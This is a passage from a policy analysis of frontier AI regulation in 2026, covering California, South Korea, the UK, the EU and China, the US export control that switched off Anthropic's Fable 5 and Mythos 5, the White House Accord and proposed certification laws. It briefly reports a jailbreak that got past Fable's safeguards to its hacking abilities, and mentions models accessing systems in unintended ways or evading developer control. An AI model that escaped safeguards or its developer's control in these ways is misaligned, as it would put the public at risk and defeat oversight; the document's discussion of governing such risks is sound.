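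The "trust" half of the law, which requires companies to publish, therefore applied from the first day, while the state was still building the "verify" half. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the emergency office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. The public will see little of what the office learns until it starts releasing anonymised summaries in 2027.

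Singer and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to SB 53, which they consider a first step, and some of them have ties to it. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 state report that first proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the emergency office. Their sympathy and ties make their list of unfinished work more credible, since they have no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

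California has since begun to address verification. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two further laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The laws could supply the examiners that SB 53 lacks, but it will take time to learn whether the auditors are any good.

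### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to very capable systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not require the ministry's approval before launch. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

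Such a fine is negligible for a company the size of OpenAI. The order to stop a violation matters more, since a company that openly defied it would risk its business in Korea. The Act also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative there, so that officials have someone to send the order to.

The United Kingdom has a capable government tester, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires anyone to use it. The institute, which tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, examines models before release by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand access, delay a launch or fine a company that ignores its findings. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but testing remains voluntary.

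This arrangement has produced better technical evidence than most of the binding laws. Developers share unreleased models with the institute partly because its findings help them and partly because it cannot punish them. But a developer with something to hide can decline. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but a Project Midas tracker cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and the other leading developers a C or worse.

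### Licence, certificate or disclosure?

Judged by what happens if a developer refuses to take part or does badly, the laws amount to the following.

| Law | What triggers it | Who tests | Before release | Can an authority stop it? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Developer, usually with outsiders under the Code | Notification; also a report from Code signatories | Yes, by a request backed by fines | Safety duty with later enforcement |
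| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Sensitive use or regulated product | Provider or an independent body | Conformity assessment | Yes | Compulsory certificate, often self-issued |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Provider, then officials | Assessment and filing | Yes | Licence for the service |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for large companies | Developer | Published report | No | Duty to disclose |
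| New York (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Developer | Published framework | No | Duty to disclose |
| Illinois | Frontier models | Developer and outside evaluator | Published framework | No shutdown requirement | Duty to disclose, with outside evaluation |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, for the safety duties | Developer | No approval | Yes, for violations | Safety duty with small fines |
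| United Kingdom | Developer's agreement | Government institute | Nothing compulsory | No | Voluntary testing |

In China, a company may not lawfully offer a chatbot to the public without what the country calls a filing, so the filing works as a licence. European certificates will also be compulsory, but each will cover a product for a particular use, and in many cases the company will issue the certificate itself.

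ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is right about the three American states but too strong for the European Union, where a developer must reduce systemic risks and the Commission can decide that it has not done enough. If Harrow published an honest report showing that Tern was dangerous and then released Tern anyway, it would have complied with California's law but probably broken the EU's.

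But even in Europe, Tern could be on sale for months before the Commission reached that conclusion. None of these laws requires a developer to convince an authority, before release, that a general-purpose model is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The closest are those of China, where officials must clear a service before release, and the European Union, where developers' duties cover those risks. No country has yet combined the two in a statute, although in June 2026 the US government showed that it could hold back a model without one.

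## How did the United States come to control model releases in 2026?

At the start of June 2026, no federal law allowed an official to delay the release of an AI model, and the Trump administration opposed creating one. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had caused Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and OpenAI had postponed a public launch at the government's request. Congress still had not passed such a law. The government's new influence came from an executive order that expressly ruled out licensing, and from export rules that nobody had used to control access to an AI model.

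### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

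The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before it is released to those partners. If Tern belonged to an American developer that planned to give it to partners on 1 September, officials could start testing as early as 2 August. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it.

Because the test covers only cyber abilities, it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about frontier models in its own systems, which could attract attackers.

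Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This wording limits only what agencies can do under section 3. Another provision preserves their existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was built on Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant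 to keep users from its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government relaxed the control in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure therefore regained the more powerful model before ordinary customers regained Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. On 30 June, the government told Anthropic in another letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

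David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. By this account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his telling, the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. The narrower legal reason in the letter was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

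Anthropic described a much smaller problem in a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The company said that the letter contained no specific details, and that officials had told it about a way around Fable's safeguards. It believed that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities in only one instance, and that the same technique would unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic said the flaws the tester found this way were minor and that the government already knew about them. It argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would halt almost all new releases by frontier developers. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

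Both accounts may be partly right. Testers can find some way to jailbreak every leading model, so a rule that withdrew any model with a known jailbreak would withdraw them all. But even a narrow jailbreak can be serious if the underlying model is much better at hacking than its competitors. Neither account compares what skilled attackers could do in the same number of hours with a jailbroken Fable and with GPT-5.5, a comparison that would largely settle the dispute.

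The government left much else unexplained. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted on 15 June that Commerce had not made public what the threat was, what steps would remove it, or whether other models had similar weaknesses. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

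Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This is good evidence of hostility, but it doesn't show that Commerce invented the danger, since a real warning from Amazon would have reached a friendly administration too.

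The episode also showed that a developer could cooperate with a government review before release and still lose its model afterwards, without having changed it. Both the United States and the United Kingdom had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank that strongly criticised the control.

### OpenAI asks first

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

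At least 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's preview and its clearance. No licence requirement applied to the model, and the voluntary framework was not yet finished. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI could lawfully have launched as planned, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

### The framework that stayed secret

Officials finished the framework in early August. On 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration then declined to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers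 from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them.

A start-up that has never seen the rules cannot know whether its next model will need a review, whereas a large company that attended the meeting can plan its launch around them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework, though they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen.

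De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sets out what a published version should contain.

| Question | What was public in early August | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Models with advanced cyber abilities, as the NSA's director decides after a classified test | Public categories and a standard of evidence, so that developers can predict the answer before training ends |
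| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners; no rule for a late decision | A maximum period, then release by default |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Clear criteria and a named decision-maker |
| How can a developer object? | No published procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to report | Yearly figures, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

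De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review models with strong hacking abilities, and that the tests should stay classified. Under export law, officials have kept their assessment methods secret while publishing the thresholds for control, which for decades included encryption key lengths and hardware speeds. An AI equivalent would be harder to write because cyber ability has no simple unit like key length, but the government could at least name the kinds of attack that would trigger a review.

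Release by default is the most debatable demand, because it could allow the release of a model that testers had not finished examining. But without it, a slow review could become a ban that nobody has to justify. De Mooy would let the government keep a restriction if it named a legal power and stated its reasons, which seems a fair compromise.

De Mooy also cites a report that, a few days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, so any such instruction cannot have covered all its work, but it may still keep the public from learning what officials find in American models.

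### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every kind. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

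The commitments fit on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure its models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways";
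- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- make an independent committee of the board responsible for oversight, with reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices. The text adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

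The Accord covers more risks than the June order, because it includes biological and chemical threats and models that exceed their instructions. It also applies during training, which most laws do not cover. But it sets no minimum score for models and does not make release depend on the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

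Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord created no new legal requirement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a change of direction from June, when the government wanted to examine models itself, to September, when it endorsed checks that companies arrange. However, the Accord did not withdraw the June order, so the two now operate side by side. On 4 October, Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

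The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced. SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
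| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Four weeks is very little time to find an auditor who understands frontier models. The order is also odd, because companies must hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January may have to judge a company against its own written standards. Such an audit would help find controls that don't work, but it would not amount to certification.

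### Voluntary review or licence?

The Center for American Progress argues that a combination of events, rather than any single step, has given the United States a licensing system. The government now sets the standard for a release, helps choose who gets the model first, and has told at least one company when it could open the model to everyone. The centre sees Anthropic's treatment in June as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse. In *License to Model* (2026), a briefing for companies, the law firm HSF Kramer more cautiously asks how voluntary a review can be after the government has used export controls against a developer's latest model.

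The administration's formal position is that it has no system for approving model releases. Its June order disclaims mandatory licensing, its framework is voluntary, and its Accord leaves enforcement to the companies. Sacks describes the export control as a response to one jailbreak and one company's refusal to act, not as part of such a system. The quick withdrawal of the control gives this position some support, because the government could have kept the control if it had wanted a permanent licence requirement for Fable.

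But Sacks's account is also the best evidence for the critics. If it is accurate, the government asked a company to fix or withdraw a model, the company declined, and the government then made it unlawful to keep distributing the model to foreigners without a licence. A developer that knows this has good reason to treat the next request as an order. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, because OpenAI complied and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Together, the two cases make it reasonable to say that, at least in the summer of 2026, large American developers in practice needed a licence for models with strong hacking abilities. Whether the system has worked that way since is harder to judge while the framework stays secret.

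In some respects the system is worse than an ordinary licence, because a licensed company normally knows which standard it met, can rely on the decision until something changes, and can appeal against a refusal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use a secret process to favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

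The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the control itself. It argues that because all software has weaknesses that need patching, the government would gain a kill switch it could use whenever someone reported a weakness. It adds that the administration's own AI Action Plan promised to keep companies free of "bureaucratic red tape". The argument is stronger against withdrawing models for minor flaws than against a power that officials could use only for severe ones.

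### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in California is considered to have exported it to Canada.

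The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its letter to Anthropic was the first to control access to an AI model, and it covered all foreigners worldwide.

Whether the law allows this depends on what Anthropic would be exporting when a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible answers.

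| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Mainly foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who get those answers | The letter named the models, not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the model over the internet | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

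The weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. A control limited to the weights would not have affected customers, but it could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Answers could plausibly be treated as exports if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools, which would support a control on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

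The widest reading has the most evidence against it. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill responds to a perceived "cloud loophole" in the department's powers, which suggests that Commerce does not already have this power.

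The government could reply that a foreign laboratory that collects enough of a chatbot's answers may gradually gain the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an older distinction in the regulations between source code, which programmers write, and object code, the translated version that computers run. Someone with enough patience can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. The comparison is good but not exact, because a large company can automate distillation and gain a great deal from it.

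The letter's two legal grounds also have problems. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It could justify stopping Russian military intelligence from using Fable, but it is a strange basis for stopping a Canadian legal-software engineer. The other, a provision of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is the stronger ground for controlling the model because Congress wrote it for new technologies, but it leaves open whether remote use is an export.

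*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of technology they exist to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyber weapon, it was prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That is a convincing reason to act quickly, but it does not give the department a legal power it lacks. A judge might still give officials the benefit of the doubt in the first days of an emergency.

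### Major questions and free speech

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Fable control looks like a good candidate for the doctrine because the recalled model served hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, the department's earlier opinions conflicted with the control, and Congress was still debating whether to grant the power. The doctrine can also apply to decisions involving foreign affairs. May (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, reports that the Supreme Court applied it in *Learning Resources v. Trump* when it struck down tariffs the president had imposed under an emergency-powers law.

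The government could answer that a tariff raises money from the whole economy, while an export letter addresses one company's security problem under a statute written for such problems. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned readers who expected Anthropic to win easily. The government's argument would be stronger for a control on sales to China than for a control that covers everyone outside the United States.

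Mark and Scher conclude that courts would generally accept approval rules once Congress had given an agency the power to impose them. In their view, the Constitution allows licensing. The June dispute mixed this issue with a separate one, whether existing law already gave officials that power. The second issue was the weak point, because officials had to find the power in a law that does not mention AI models.

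The First Amendment still restricts how a licence can work. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before speaking or publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review a ban. If judges treat a model's answers or its published weights as speech, the Constitution may require similar safeguards for an AI licence, including the deadline, written reasons and appeal that De Mooy demands. Judges may instead treat a restriction on hacking ability as a rule about what software does rather than what it expresses, which would be easier to defend.

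The Constitution also forbids officials from punishing a company for its speech, even through powers they could otherwise use lawfully. Anthropic has already won on this ground in California, in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) granted the company judgment on its First Amendment claim without a trial, and found that the government's actions had chilled speech and threatened to cripple the company. A parallel case in Washington has gone less well for Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Neither case concerns the export letter. A company that received a similar letter could cite the California ruling, but would need its own evidence that Commerce acted because of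 something the company had said.

### The suit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the export control in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek an immediate order blocking its enforcement.

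Legion argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). IEEPA bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and Legion claimed that Fable and its answers qualify. But the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which contains no such bar, although its regulations exempt some published software. Legion also invoked the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that statute's provisions on judicial review.

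Legion dropped the suit in July, after Commerce had lifted the control and Anthropic had restored access, so no judge ruled on these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

A short export control is difficult to challenge because officials can lift it before a court rules. A challenge to encryption controls ended similarly. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding decision on the question.

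If it became law, the Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute by letting Commerce regulate remote access to items that export rules already cover. Officials would still have to show that a model is such an item. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it under an existing category for newly controlled technologies. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and a court would have a written rule to review.

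## Who should certify models, and who should be able to block them?

Under a published export rule, developers would know when they need a licence, but the Commerce Department would still decide who gets one. Companies, researchers and members of Congress have proposed other ways to divide responsibility for testing models, paying for the tests, blocking releases and hearing appeals. Most agree that outsiders should examine the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when the outsiders find something alarming.

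### Four proposals and one dangerous result

Suppose Harrow were an American company, and a week before launch an outside tester found that Tern could plan an attack on a power grid despite its filters.

Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would test Harrow's model and could recommend stronger safeguards, but it could not block the launch. Harrow would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, Harrow could launch without penalty. The evaluation would still matter for government sales, because OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had one.

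Anthropic's framework would require Harrow to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report, examine Harrow's most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic thinks governments should ultimately have a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers several options instead of a single plan. In the option that limits officials most, an agency could act only on one of four violations:

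- Harrow had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- Harrow's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until Harrow corrected the problem or, in an extreme case, limits on a model already in use. It might have to ask a court for any of these. The finding about the power grid would count as the fourth violation. But if only the government's own testers had found the danger, the agency could not act on their result and would instead have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time.

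In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Of the four proposals, only this one would eventually require a licence. Tern would then stay off the market until Harrow fixed it.

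Hassabis does not explain what happens if the body is late, or how a developer could appeal. Brokerage firms can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. An AI body would probably need a similar appeals process. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers for certification instead of banning uncertified models. A government commission would license several private certifiers, and each developer could choose one. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when the harm came from someone else's misuse of its model. If criminals used a certified Tern to black out a city, a hospital there could not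 sue Harrow unless Harrow had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Harrow could also release Tern without a certificate, but it would not have this protection.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which do not have to compensate the victims of their customers' crimes. The comparison is weaker when a model provides instructions for the crime. Protecting AI developers in the same way would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except a criminal who cannot pay. Ball is open to limiting the protection, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

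### The bill in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined transparency duties with audits. It was almost 270 pages long and could have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. In July, they introduced the part on catastrophic risk in the House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

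The bill creates a market for licensed private verifiers, called independent verification organisations. A developer must hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk low enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavourable one.

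Under the June draft, a developer that disclosed an alarming result could still release its model. The new bill adds an emergency power, which would work as follows if Harrow were large enough to need a verifier.

1. The verifier decides that Tern poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict Tern with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Harrow normally gets a chance to respond first, unless the danger is too close.
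3. Harrow has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding on the current facts.
5. Harrow can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Before a final order, no court can review whether the danger is real, though Harrow could still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. The government could therefore have kept Fable offline for the same 18 days in June without having to convince a judge. But it would have had to state its reasons, tell Anthropic what would end the order, and inform Congress within three days.

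The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could still avoid the procedure by sending another export letter with a reason similar to the one in the letter to Anthropic, which cited the risk of diversion to foreign military-intelligence users.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, identifies a larger gap in the bill, which never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. Sexton wants CAISI or private verifiers to conduct a compulsory pre-release review, and would bar any model that fails from the market. Sexton considers voluntary testing inadequate because developers can withdraw at any time. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification and once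 had Ball as a fellow, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, because a model that could help build a weapon may not count as an "imminent" risk until somebody tries to use it that way.

The bill would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first available verifier, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. If the department took the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law.

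The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The override has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply at once, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The override also has no expiry date. The June draft limited its override of state model laws to three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

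Congress has made limited progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that bills carrying most of the original package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was before a different committee and had not had a hearing. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

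Anthropic has also proposed a bill to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report from October, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. The judge could grant one only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

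| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who can refuse release | If the tester is late | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus outside auditors | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for auditors | Nobody | Developer may release | No binding decision to appeal against |
| Anthropic, June | Developer and independent evaluator | Public money or a shared industry fund, among other options | An agency or a court, for listed violations | Release need not wait, but a missing review can be a violation | Fast court review |
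| Hassabis | Standards body with federal agencies | Mostly industry | The standards body, in the later stage | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ball | Private certifier of the developer's choice | Private money | Nobody | Developer may release without protection from lawsuits | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier | Developer | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Release need not wait | Hearing, then court after a final order |

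### Capture and evaluator shopping

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Ball points out that this can happen without corruption, because officials in a technical field depend on the companies' expertise and may gradually adopt their point of view. Ball also worries that doctors, lawyers and teachers who feel threatened by AI could press a single powerful regulator to require a licensed human to check AI's work. Several competing certifiers would be harder to lobby. This is a good argument against a regulator with power over every use of AI, but a weaker one against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, since a lawyers' association, for example, gains little from a rule about biological weapons.

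The body Hassabis proposes looks the most vulnerable to capture, because the industry would provide most of its money and initially help develop its tests. Hassabis would put independent experts on its board and have it eventually write secret tests of its own. But it would depend on the companies most at the start, when it sets its first standards.

The companies' proposals also suit their own interests. OpenAI would leave release decisions to developers and replace state laws with a single federal one. Google could easily afford its share of an industry levy, and the requirement to pass the tests could apply to its foreign and open-weight rivals. Anthropic's October bill would make it much harder for the government to repeat what it did to the company in June. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but the parts that go against them deserve more weight, such as OpenAI's support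 for compulsory testing and Anthropic's position that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Evaluator shopping is a related problem, in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator. It can do harm even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, and their errors are independent. If the developer can consult five evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report misses the danger rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

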